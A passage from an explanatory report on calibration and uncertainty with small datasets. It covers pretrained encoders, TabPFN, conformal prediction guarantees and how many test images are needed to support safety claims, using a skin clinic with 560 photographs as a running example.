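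This is not so surprising, because the score is a distance and was not trained to be a probability. Adding reference patches can shorten the distance to the nearest one but never lengthen it, so every score, including those of faulty parts, stays the same or falls. Khan and Krawczyk turned the scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. The ECE fell to 0.054 with one reference picture and 0.038 with 16. On VisA, a harder inspection dataset, it fell from 0.350 to 0.074 with one reference picture.

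Platt scaling needs labelled pictures of both good and faulty parts. The researchers took them from a fifth of the test set. For MVTec AD, that fifth would include about 250 pictures of defects, or around 17 per category. A factory that had only one picture of a good part could run the detector but could not calibrate it this way.

Pretraining also did not make the detector robust to attack. A single-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 lowered the AUROC from 0.965 to 0.611. Using 16 reference pictures instead of one made no difference. A stronger attack might have lowered the AUROC further.

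The rescaled probabilities could help detect the attack, since their average entropy was 0.12 for unaltered pictures and 0.49 for attacked ones, where the maximum for two classes is 0.69. Khan and Krawczyk did not test whether an attacker who knew about this check could keep the entropy low.

Pretrained models cope better with changes that aren't designed to fool them. Bensaid and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 16 ImageNet pictures per class and tested them on four altered versions of the dataset, including sketches and artistic renditions. With PE-Core-L, accuracy was 84.7% on ordinary ImageNet and averaged 82.8% on the altered versions. With CLIP, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 58.5%. Calibration can also stay good under such changes. In Ahamed and colleagues' tests on ImageNet variants, tuning with MaPLe raised accuracy on the tuned classes from 60.5% to 70.2% and lowered the calibration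 error from 3.92% to 3.00%.

### Flat uncertainty in a fine-tuned language model

A model can be well calibrated on average and still give no sign that it was trained on too few examples. This may have happened with Phi-2, a pretrained language model from Microsoft. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned it on different shares of two datasets, one of which contains pairs of questions from Quora, and its uncertainty stayed flat.

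They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. They then estimated uncertainty by placing a bell curve around the trained value of each added parameter. The more precisely the data determine a parameter, the narrower its curve should be.

Rosso and colleagues attribute the flat result to the sheer amount of pretraining data, but the measurement itself suggests other explanations. The curves cover only the added parameters, so any error in the frozen ones is invisible. The assumed prior may also be too strong. As in linear regression, the variance for a single parameter in a simplified network is

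$$\frac{1}{cN + \lambda}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $c$ is the information each provides and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. Suppose $c$ is 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts the variance by 98%. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, it cuts it by only 9%, which would look almost flat on a graph. In Rosso and colleagues' own tests of a small network with weaker priors, uncertainty did fall as expected once there were enough data.

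A flat curve therefore does not show that the model has learned all it needs. If the clinic used a similar method and found the same reported uncertainty with 100 photographs as with 500, it would still have to check whether the error rate on held-out photographs had fallen. The result also comes from one model, Phi-2, and Rosso and colleagues did not repeat the test with a pretrained image encoder.

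### TabPFN and other models for tables

Many small datasets are tables, with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. TabPFN is a pretrained model for such data. It takes the labelled rows together with the new ones and outputs class probabilities for the new rows in a single pass, without changing its parameters.

TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial tables generated from random causal models and random neural networks. For each table, it had to predict hidden labels from the visible ones, with the same loss, $-\ln p$, that image classifiers use. The model that minimises this loss over all the tables gives the probabilities Bayes' rule would give if every table came from this generator. TabPFN should therefore learn to be less certain when a table has few rows, which ensembles trained on few images often fail to do.

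The main weakness of pretraining on artificial tables is the assumption that they resemble real data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that real loan data may differ systematically from these tables, which could worsen both calibration and accuracy.

The most detailed recent evidence on calibration comes from *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The study used frozen encoders to turn images, texts and sound recordings into rows of numbers, then compared TabPFN with eight other classifiers in 22,820 tests. TabPFN had the best average rank on ECE and on the loss, but logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, was very slightly ahead on accuracy.

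The advantage was less clear with the smallest training sets. With five examples per class, TabPFN's accuracy was 74.2%, against 78.7% for logistic regression. TabPFN had the lowest average ECE when there were 20 or more examples per class. With 100 examples for each of ten classes, the other classifiers' average ECE was 2.1 to 5.3 times as high as TabPFN's, depending on the type of data. When the researchers applied temperature scaling to the other classifiers, the gap in ECE disappeared, but TabPFN was still more accurate.

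TabPFN also improved calibration after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned encoders with ordinary output layers had average ECEs of 0.13 to 0.23. Replacing the output layer with TabPFN lowered the ECE to 0.07 with 5 to 20 examples per class and to 0.04 with 50 to 100.

The clinic's 80 photographs per disease would be in this second range, and TabPFN would not need a separate calibration set. But none of the five image datasets in the study was medical, so the clinic could not assume that the calibration would carry over to its photographs. It would still have to keep some of them for testing.

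There is less evidence from ordinary tables. In *LROO Rug Pull Detector* (2026), which tries to identify fraudulent cryptocurrency projects, TabPFN had a modestly lower loss than the other models compared. Loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so the difference could reflect better accuracy, better calibration or both. Researchers are already using TabPFN on small medical datasets, where poor calibration could affect patients. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, lists applications such as predicting the risk of coronary heart disease.

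### Where pretraining helps least

Pretraining helps less when the new data are unlike the data the encoder learned from. Zhang and colleagues used an encoder pretrained on general audio to recognise spoken digits. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features of five recordings of each digit was right only 21% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same kind of classifier reached 87% accuracy on everyday images with a DINOv2 encoder.

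With 20 recordings per digit, fine-tuning the whole encoder gave 90% accuracy, compared with 54% for the linear classifier. With only five, fine-tuning did slightly worse than the linear classifier because the fine-tuned model overfitted.

With 50 recordings per digit, the fine-tuned model was right about 99% of the time but very poorly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.79, which implies an average confidence of only about 20%. The researchers had ended training once accuracy on held-out recordings stopped improving, before confidence had risen. A user who sent every prediction below 80% confidence for human review would have sent nearly all of them, although almost none were wrong.

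Results are more encouraging for satellite images, at least for ordinary colour ones. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, untuned CLIP recognised 57% of the satellite images in the tuned classes. CoOp raised this to 90% with 16 labelled images per class and lowered the calibration error from 8.4% to 1.8%. On the new classes, however, the calibration error was 11.9%. The tests do not cover multispectral images, because CLIP, like the pretrained network that Brigato and colleagues used, accepts only three colour channels.

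Medical images remain difficult even for models pretrained on them. In *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), an existing tuning method had 76.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 15.5%. Adding a loss term reduced the error only to 13.6%. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, MaPLe had similar accuracy on the new classes but less than half the calibration error. The methods and datasets differ, so this comparison is rough.

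*MVC-Bench* (2026) compares calibration methods for general and medical models in more than 1,600 experiments on medical images. It proposes another loss term, based on the gaps between class scores. This term gave the lowest calibration error in 10 of 12 settings when the test images came from the same source as the training images. When conditions changed, it was competitive but not always best.

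More labelled images per class also improved both accuracy and calibration in *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models*. A clinic with 80 photographs per disease might therefore get a less well calibrated model if it trained on only 16 of them and saved the rest for testing than if it trained on most of them.

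## What conformal prediction guarantees with a small calibration set

If a clinic sets a target of 90%, conformal prediction produces sets of diagnoses that contain the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, however few photographs the clinic calibrates on. The average is over many possible calibration sets, so a clinic that calibrates once, on 20 photographs, could easily get sets that contain the correct diagnosis 84% or 96% of the time.

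### The procedure

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it for any classifier that outputs class probabilities. Suppose a trained network tells moles, melanoma and eczema apart, and the clinic has nine more labelled photographs for calibration. To keep the example small, the target is 80% coverage, so the allowed error rate $\alpha$ is 0.2.

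1. For each calibration photograph, the clinic subtracts the probability of the correct diagnosis from one. A high score means that the network was badly wrong. The nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
2. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $n$ is the number of calibration photographs. Here $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.70.
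3. For a new patient, the output is every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 30%.

| New patient | Mole | Melanoma | Eczema | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | mole |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | mole or melanoma |
| C | 34% | 33% | 33% | mole, melanoma or eczema |

The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the threshold, so the output contains the true diagnosis 80% of the time.

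This argument also explains the $n+1$. With 20 photographs and a target of 90%, the 18th score might seem the obvious threshold, but its average coverage is only 18/21, or 86%. The corrected rule uses the 19th score, with an average of 19/21, or 90.5%. In general, if no two scores are equal,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the true answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores made of random noise give valid coverage, but the prediction sets are then useless because they are large, random selections of diagnoses.

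The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one population of patients satisfy this assumption, but it may fail if the network is calibrated on last year's patients and then used at another hospital.

### The coverage of a system calibrated once

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, stresses that the guarantee applies before the calibration set is drawn. Once the clinic has set its threshold, the coverage is fixed but unknown, and may be above or below the target.

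Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, derive how far that number is likely to be from the target. Coverage is the share of all future cases whose scores are no higher than the threshold. If we replace each calibration score by the share of all cases at or below it, the results are random numbers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a well-known distribution:

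$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}}$$

For a target of 90% and 100 calibration cases, $k$ is 91 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{91 \times 10/(101^2 \times 102)}$, or about 0.03. The table includes 56 cases because that is a tenth of the clinic's 560 skin photographs.

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
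|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th score | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 17.6% |
| 56 | 52nd score | 91.2% | 3.7 points | 6.3% |
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 0.9 points | almost zero |

The clinic's risk with 56 cases is close to its risk with 100 only because rounding $k$ up from 51.3 to 52 happens to make the threshold more conservative.

The distribution depends only on the target and the number of calibration cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) therefore proposes using it to choose the size of the calibration set, which a clinic could do before labelling any photographs. The distribution requires slightly more than exchangeability. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), the cases must be independent draws and no two scores may be equal. If the 56 photographs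 came from only 20 patients, they would not be independent, and the coverage would probably vary more than the table shows.

The minimum number of calibration cases needed for a useful prediction set rises with the coverage target, from nine at 90% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. With 98 cases and a 99% target, $k$ is 99 × 0.99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there are only 98 scores. The only way to keep the guarantee is then to output every diagnosis for every patient or, when the model predicts a number, an infinitely wide interval. Even with 99 cases, the threshold is the highest score, so one mislabelled photograph could determine it.

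Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the usual guarantee misleads doctors because it assumes a new calibration set before each round of use. In practice, a hospital calibrates once or rarely. The researchers trained a network on 10,000 microscope images of colon tissue, then calibrated it many times on small sets, with a target coverage of 90%, meaning that 90% of prediction sets should contain the correct label. With ten images per calibration set, 19% of the calibrations had coverage below 85%. This shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per set.

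The theoretical figure is almost the same. With ten calibration cases, the threshold is the highest score, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall within the lowest 85% of scores in the population. The chance of that is $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%.

### A guarantee for a single system

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that about 46% of calibrated systems have less than 90% coverage and about 10% have less than 86%. They propose a different promise. The user chooses a minimum coverage $C_{\min}$ and a confidence level $1-\delta$, and the threshold is the lowest score for which

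$$P(\text{coverage} \ge C_{\min}) \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability comes from the same Beta distribution. The procedure is otherwise unchanged.

To guarantee at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, a user with 100 calibration cases has to take the 96th-lowest score instead of the 91st, which raises the average coverage to 95%. The clinic with 56 cases would take the 55th instead of the 52nd, for an average of 96.5%. With 1,000 cases, the average is only about 91.5%, so the two methods give nearly the same coverage. With fewer than 29 cases, even the highest score is too low to give this guarantee.

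The higher threshold makes intervals wider or prediction sets larger. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues studied models that predict a number in place of slow engineering simulations. In their main example, the prediction errors follow a bell curve, and for errors of that shape the higher threshold widens the typical interval by about 19% with 100 calibration cases and 5% with 1,000. For a classifier, the increase in set size depends on how often the network is badly wrong. If users find the results too vague, they can accept a lower minimum coverage or less confidence.

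A clinic that has already calibrated in the standard way can use the same distribution to calculate a lower bound on its coverage. With 56 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it can be 95% confident that its coverage is at least about 84%.

### Labels that must serve two purposes

The clinic also needs labelled photographs to adapt a pretrained model to its diseases. It cannot simply reuse them for calibration, because a model usually gives the correct label a higher probability on photographs it was trained on. Suppose adaptation pushes that probability above 95% for every labelled photograph. All the scores are then below 0.05, and the output for a new patient includes only diagnoses with more than 95% probability, so many patients will get an empty set. In *LATA*, Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) call this reuse "double dipping" and warn that it voids the guarantee even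 when accuracy improves.

Splitting the labels avoids the problem but leaves fewer for each purpose. Two methods from 2025 use all the labels. Both are for medical vision-language models, which are CLIP-like models trained on medical images and text.

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) builds on full conformal prediction, an older method. To decide whether melanoma belongs in a new patient's set, the method adds the patient's photograph to the labelled ones as if melanoma were the correct label. It fits the classifier to all of them and keeps melanoma unless the new photograph's score is unusually high compared with the rest. It then repeats this for every other diagnosis. When the diagnosis being tested is the true one, the new photograph has been treated exactly like the others, so the ranking argument still applies.

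The clinic therefore has to fit seven classifiers per patient. The researchers made this practical by freezing the encoder and replacing gradual training with a single calculation. It adds up the features of a class's labelled images and the features of its name, so the name counts as much as one image. On a skin dataset with 16 classes, this took about 30 milliseconds per image, compared with at least 2.8 seconds for ordinary training.

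The researchers tested three models, for microscope slides, retina photographs and chest X-rays, on nine datasets with 4 to 19 classes. Each test used up to 16 labelled images per class, and they repeated it with 20 random draws. Adapting the models raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points. When they simply reused the adaptation labels for calibration, coverage fell below the target. Full conformal adaptation kept average coverage close to the target, and its prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from split conformal prediction on the unadapted model. Both methods still missed the target on some datasets. The researchers attribute this to differences between patients and to using labelled sets with equal numbers of images per class when the test data had unequal numbers.

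The other method, SCA-T, adapts the model without matching any image to its label. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, pool the calibration images with the new patients' images. They then adjust the classifier to make its predictions more decisive while keeping the predicted share of each class close to its share among the calibration labels. They use the individual labels only afterwards, to set the threshold, so the adaptation treats calibration and test images nearly the same way.

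The experiments used the same three models and nine datasets, with an average of 16 calibration images per class and 100 random draws. The results below are for a coverage target of 90%. TransCLIP is an earlier method that also adapts to unlabelled images.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.1% | 89.4% | 4.00 |
| TransCLIP | 54.8% | 72.6% | 2.16 |
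| SCA-T | 55.2% | 89.8% | 3.30 |

TransCLIP produced the smallest prediction sets, but more than a quarter of them omitted the true answer. SCA-T shrank the sets by nearly 18% without losing coverage. However, it improved accuracy much less than adaptation with labels does, and it depends on the unadapted model being reasonably good.

The 27% gain from full conformal adaptation also overstates the benefit to a clinic, because it was measured against a model that had not been adapted at all. A clinic's real alternative is to adapt on half its labels and calibrate on the other half. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) compared the full conformal approach with this split, using CLIP on eleven public datasets, again with an average of 16 labelled images per class. At 90% coverage, the average set size was 2.2 for both approaches. The median was 1.8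 for full conformal sets and 2.1 with the split, and the share of sets containing a single answer was 69% and 64%, respectively. The main benefit of the full conformal approach was steadier coverage, which varied about 20% more between draws when the labels were split.

With only four images per class, the full conformal method's average coverage was slightly below the target, while the split method's coverage varied by about 4.5 points in either direction. The researchers made the full method fast enough for ImageNet by reducing the time per image from an estimated 500 seconds to about 0.03, but their shortcut in fitting the classifier means that the formal guarantee no longer strictly holds.

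Engineers with small datasets also have to decide whether to hold back some of their data for calibration. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, advise against splitting scarce data and test an alternative called the jackknife+. The jackknife+ trains one model for each labelled example, leaving that example out, and uses the errors on the omitted examples for calibration. When the target coverage is 90%, it guarantees only 80%, but actual coverage is usually close to 90%.

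### Subgroups and changed conditions

None of these methods ensures the chosen coverage for each disease or group of patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives an example in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. Coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients still averages just over 90%.

Coverage was also uneven across diseases in a set of skin images with seven conditions. After calibration on 500 images, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma.

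One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each disease, but this divides the calibration set. The clinic's 56 photographs include eight of each disease, one fewer than the nine needed for 90% coverage, so every patient's set would have to list all seven diseases.

Coverage is sometimes similar across groups. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), it stayed fairly stable across age, gender, smoking and other subgroups of an oral cancer dataset. To check this for its own patients, a clinic would need enough labelled cases from each group.

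Even the overall guarantee can fail when conditions change, because the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the Beta distribution may then be wrong too. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three medical centres and tested it on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new centres restored it, but a clinic with 560 photographs in total would not have enough images to do the same.

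Coverage also failed when the centres stayed the same but the proportion of images with tumours changed. The skin clinic has this problem from the start, because it has 80 photographs of each of the seven diseases, but some of the diseases are more common than others among its patients. If the clinic knows from its records how common each disease is, it can weight the calibration cases to match. Coverage then becomes more variable, because it depends mostly on the few photographs of common diseases.

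Even with full coverage of the right patients, prediction sets can be of little use when there are few possible answers. If the only answers are "benign" and "malignant", a set that contains both gives the doctor no information. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions this way, most of the sets contained both. A clinic might refer those patients to a doctor and trust the network on the rest, but the guarantee does not apply separately to the patients who remain. A system could achieve 90% coverage by returning both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%.

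## How much evidence of safety a small test set gives

A few hundred test images can show that a network's error rate is below about 1%, but many safety targets are far stricter. A test set of that size also measures calibration poorly and usually cannot confirm the small gains in accuracy that papers on medical imaging report. Few test sets are random samples of the images the network will process in use, but these limits apply even to those that are.

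### Tests without a failure

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it meets in use. A randomly chosen test input then passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent inputs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, a test of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of finding no failure, so a perfect score on 100 inputs is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the chance of a perfect score at that rate must be no more than 5%:

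$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. By this rule, 500 test images without a mistake support only a failure rate below 0.6%, and supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 images without a mistake. If the clinic trained on 112 of its 560 skin photographs and tested on the other 448, a perfect score would support an error rate below 0.7%. For any single disease, with 64 test photographs, it would support only a rate below 4.6%.

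The same arithmetic applies to false alarms in factory inspection. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that a developer needs at least 299 independent pictures of good parts to claim, with 95% confidence, that a detector raises a false alarm on at most 1% of good parts. With the 150 pictures in its experiment, the lowest limit a developer could claim was about 2%.

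Most networks make some mistakes, and each one raises the requirement.

| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the failure rate after 500 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 2.1% | 105,000 |

A system whose failure rate is within the limit can also fail the test by chance. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is half that, 30,000 tests have a 22% chance of finding no failure. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. With both risks at 5%, this example requires about 315,000 tests.

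These calculations also assume that the developer fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that avoids this problem. After each random test, the developer updates an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal an unsafe failure of a new kind, and stops once the limit is low enough. The rule suits developers who can guard against the failures they have already seen, but it gives little information about how often those failures will recur.

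### Failure rates in safety standards

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, grades safety-related parts by safety integrity level (SIL). A risk analysis determines which level a part must meet, and level 4 is for the highest risks. Goldman and Tsotsos list the maximum failure rate for each level, per use for parts that operate occasionally and per hour for parts that operate continuously. The table adds the number of failure-free tests or hours needed to show each rate with 95% confidence.

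| Level | Failures per use | Tests without a failure | Failures per hour | Hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A perfect score on 500 images would be enough for level 2 if each image counted as one use, but not for level 3. For a part that operates continuously, demonstrating even level 1 would take 34 years of operation on a single machine.

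Aviation sets a stricter limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for key components. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would take about three billion runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion runs. If developers can prove mathematically that a program works on all but a share $w$ of its inputs, they only need to test that remainder, and the number of runs falls to about three billion times $w$. If $w$ is one in a thousand, they need about three million runs. Such proofs help much less with image classifiers, because nobody can write down a mathematical definition of every picture that shows a melanoma. Goldman and Tsotsos note that existing proofs for neural networks generally cover only small changes to a given image.

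Safety limits apply to whole systems, and a system can fail much less often than its network misreads an image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause a failure on 2 flights in 10,000. The system checks 12 images and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. Suppose four detections are enough and the network misses the sign in 20% of images. If the misses are independent, the system will overlook a sign only about 6 times in 100,000. A developer could use a very small test set to show that the miss rate per image is below 20%. But the misses may not be independent, because the 12 images show the same sign moments apart, and fog or a dirty lens could affect all of them.

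### A stop-sign detector tested on 100,000 images

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give an example with a less demanding target. A car's detector may overlook at most 0.2% of stop signs without warning the rest of the system that it is unsure, and the developer wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit. On a test set of 100,000 images of stop signs, the detector has to miss fewer than 149. This is stricter than 0.2% of the images, which would be 200, because a detector that exceeds the limit could still do well on the test by luck. If the detector missed none, about 4,600 images would be enough.

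The test images come from German streets, but the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions and that the detector fails in all of them. The test then has to show a miss rate below about 0.15%, so it can include only roughly 105 misses. If 0.2% of uses fell outside the tested conditions, no test result would be good enough. Developers usually cannot calculate this share from statistics alone, so they have to combine records of past use with expert judgement.

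### When 800 images count as 20 tests

The formulas depend on the number of independent tests, which is often far smaller than the number of images in a dataset. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 20 recordings from a car, each with 40 frames. If all 800 frames were independent, a perfect score would support a failure rate below 0.4%. If the frames in each recording are so alike that the detector gets all of them right or all of them wrong, there are only 20 independent tests, and a perfect score supports a failure rate below 14%.

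Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found this problem in two well-known driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They tested detectors that find cars in lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light. The detectors rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold, to keep the average share of wrong detections among the rest below a chosen limit. When Patel and Jung counted each recording as one test, neither dataset was large enough to show that a detector met any of the limits.

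When they counted frames instead, they found that some thresholds chosen in one condition broke the limit in another, such as in rain or at long range. Thresholds that still met the limit did so by rejecting most of the vehicles the detector had correctly found, which the car would then have ignored. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the change.

The clinic should likewise count patients rather than photographs. If its 448 test photographs came from 150 people, a perfect score might support only the claim that the error rate is below about 2%.

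### Calibration error that arises by chance

A small test set can make a well-calibrated network look badly calibrated. Suppose a network gives 100 test images confidences very close to 80% and is right on exactly 80% of such images in the long run. A researcher sorts the 100 images by confidence and divides them into ten groups of ten. A group has exactly eight correct answers only 30% of the time. It has seven or nine, a gap of 0.1, 47% of the time, and larger gaps make up the rest. The average gap is

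$$\sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{10-k} \left|\frac{k}{10} - 0.8\right| \approx 0.097$$

These gaps do not cancel out in the expected calibration error (ECE), so even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.10. This would fall to about 0.03 with 1,000 images in ten groups, and to about 0.01 with 10,000. If the clinic tested a perfectly calibrated network on 56 photographs in seven groups of eight, it would get an ECE of about 0.12 by chance alone, and it could not tell that network from one with a true error of 0.04.

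Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated network whose confidence scores followed those of a real network on CIFAR10. With 200 test images and the usual 15 bins, the ECE was consistently well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated networks, so it can hide the benefit of a successful correction. It can also lead researchers to choose the wrong correction. The correction that looked best by the usual ECE also looked best by a more careful estimate for only three of the ten networks tested.

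They recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths. Their measure starts with two such bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. It agreed with the careful estimate for seven of the ten networks. An older method that estimates the bias and subtracts it worked better when the network was well calibrated.

*V-ECE* (2026) describes another measure, which uses some of the data to learn how to correct the network's confidence and the rest to check how much the correction helps. If there is too little data to learn a good correction, the result is too low rather than too high. That may be worse for a clinic, which could mistake the low result for good calibration.

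The bias that a small test set adds to expected calibration error (ECE) can be modest when a model is badly calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, the average ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 test cases to 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation across samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008. All the samples came from the same 771 cases, so the larger ones overlapped heavily, and 0.008 understates how much independent samples would vary.

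### Test sets in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image analysis, 126 on image classification and 221 on segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the existing ones, but fewer than 15% supported the claim with a statistical significance test.

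| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Middle half of test sets | 98 to 4,970 | 25 to 223 |
| Papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with more than a 30% chance of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

A claim is false here if the new method is no better than the runner-up. In classification, the median gain in accuracy was one percentage point. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that confirming such a gain requires a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median size.

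This requirement is so large because only the images on which two methods disagree help show which is better. Suppose the new method is right on 450 of 500 images and the old one on 445, with 25 images that only the new method gets right and 20 that only the old one does. This is much like getting 25 heads in 45 coin tosses, and there is roughly a 23% chance that the new method is no better. With eight times as many images and the same proportions, the split is 200 to 160, and the chance falls to about 2%.

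Segmentation needs fewer test images than classification because each image tests the method on thousands of pixels instead of giving a single right or wrong result. Christodoulou and colleagues did not have the papers' raw results, so they used other datasets to estimate how often methods agree. Their conclusions held when they assumed higher or lower agreement.

A clinic that only wants to measure its own network's accuracy needs fewer images, but still more than many clinics have. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied 19 classifiers on each of 12 tasks in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They fitted a smooth distribution to each classifier's real outputs, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of artificial test sets from it and calculated a confidence interval for each set. An interval ten percentage points wide typically required about 250 images. For balanced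 accuracy, an interval five points wide required about 1,000.

Some common methods of calculating a confidence interval also overstate certainty on very small test sets. With ten images, one version of the bootstrap gave 95% intervals that contained the true accuracy only 88% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, came close to 95%, but its intervals were about 50 percentage points wide. Balanced accuracy needed about 150 images for reasonably trustworthy intervals, compared with 50 for ordinary accuracy. Most failures occurred when some classes were much rarer than others. If the clinic's network were right on 42 of 56 test photographs, the Wilson interval would run from 62% to 84%.

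### Do larger test sets help if the images are not a random sample?

Suppose a network is right on 90% of the skin photographs on the web but only 85% of those the clinic takes, because people tend to post clear pictures of typical cases. If the clinic tests it on $n$ random photographs from the web, the expected squared error of the result is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias, here 0.05, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result, which is at most 1/4. More photographs shrink only the second term. With $\sigma^2$ at 1/4, a million web photographs tell the clinic about as much about its accuracy as 100 randomly chosen patients would.

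Goldman and Tsotsos also arrive at a sample of 100 images, using a formula based on the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. If that correlation is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the measured accuracy is as reliable as one from a random sample of 100. They conclude that a developer would have to test half of all possible images to be confident of measuring the true accuracy to within five percentage points.

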